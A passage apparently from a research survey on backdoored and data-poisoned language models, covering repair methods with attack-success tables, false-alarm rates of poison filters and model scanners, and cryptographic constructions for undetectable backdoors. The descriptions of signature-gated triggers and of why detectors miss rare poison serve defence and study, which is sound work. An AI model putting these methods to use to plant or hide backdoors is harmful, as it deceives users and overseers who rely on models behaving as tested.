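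### Removing backdoors by further training

Some repair methods try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Locphylax, which first plants two more backdoors, using triggers the defender chooses, that make the model give a fixed, harmless answer. During this training, an extra term in the loss pulls the final-layer features of the two new triggers together. The researchers found that the unknown trigger's features tend to move to the same region, so it starts to produce the harmless answer too. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the two known triggers appear, which usually removes the unknown backdoor as well.

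Lin and colleagues tested this on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by having them classify the sentiment of short texts. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for three kinds of trigger. Fine-Mixing, one of the methods they compared, blends the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean model before fine-tuning.

| Model | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
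|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The weak results of clean fine-tuning fit the earlier finding that clean data does little to remove a backdoor when it doesn't oppose the planted behaviour. Unknown triggers may not always merge with the known ones, for example when the trigger is a circumstance or a writing style. A bias without a trigger has no trigger features to merge.

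Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, say that nobody has validated this assumption in practice. Their method teaches the model unrelated data and then makes it unlearn them, which they report reduces the ASR to about 1%. They also try to preserve watermarks, the secret responses that owners use to identify their models, which a repair can easily destroy because they work much like backdoors. They describe the method as needing no clean model, but the detection step compares the suspect model with one.

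Deleting parts of the network is less reliable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the attack success rate (ASR) of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were much harder to remove. Removing 90% of the network left the models' general knowledge no better than guessing but raised the ASR of these backdoors from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

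### False alarms when poison is rare

The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments was equivalent in size to about 155 million documents of the same length as their 250 poisoned ones. A filter with TraceGuard's average rates would remove 246 of the poisoned documents and 8.4 million clean ones, so about one in 34,000 removed documents would be poisoned. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter would flag about 155,000 clean documents, which would take one person about 2,600 hours to review at one minute each.

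A developer can delete the flagged documents without reading them, and losing 0.1% of a web dataset hardly matters. Losing 5% could do more harm if the false alarms fall mostly on rare subjects or languages. The filter can miss a few poisoned documents. The four that remain would probably have no effect, since even 100 were too few in those experiments. The harder problem is reaching such high recall when poison is this rare. TraceGuard did not reach it even at poison rates of a few percent.

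False alarms are also a problem for people who scan finished models. If ten of the 100,000 models on a sharing site had backdoors, a scanner with CodeScan's false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 7,400 clean models. The site couldn't simply delete them all, so someone would have to investigate each one or use a second test.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for an attacker who trains the model. In one construction, the attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a finished model. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid signature, which requires a secret key to produce. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge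 a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor. In another construction, for a simple type of model built on random features, the attacker trains on the given data but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers. Even someone with the training data and all the parameters then can't efficiently distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

The proof doesn't directly cover an attacker who only supplies data, because this attacker can't add a signature check to the model or choose the random numbers used in training. The model has to learn the backdoor from examples, and ordinary training is poorly suited to learning a signature check because an almost correct signature is no more valid than a random one. As described earlier, models had trouble learning even a trigger that required ten strings to appear together. Backdoors learned from data often respond to parts of the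 trigger and leave memorised poison in the model, both of which scanners can look for. The developer may also still have the poisoned examples.

None of this proves that a defender can always detect backdoors planted through data. The theorem does apply to a downloaded model whose publisher controlled the training, though its strongest version covers only simple models. A user who can't trust the publisher would have to repair the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, or train another one.
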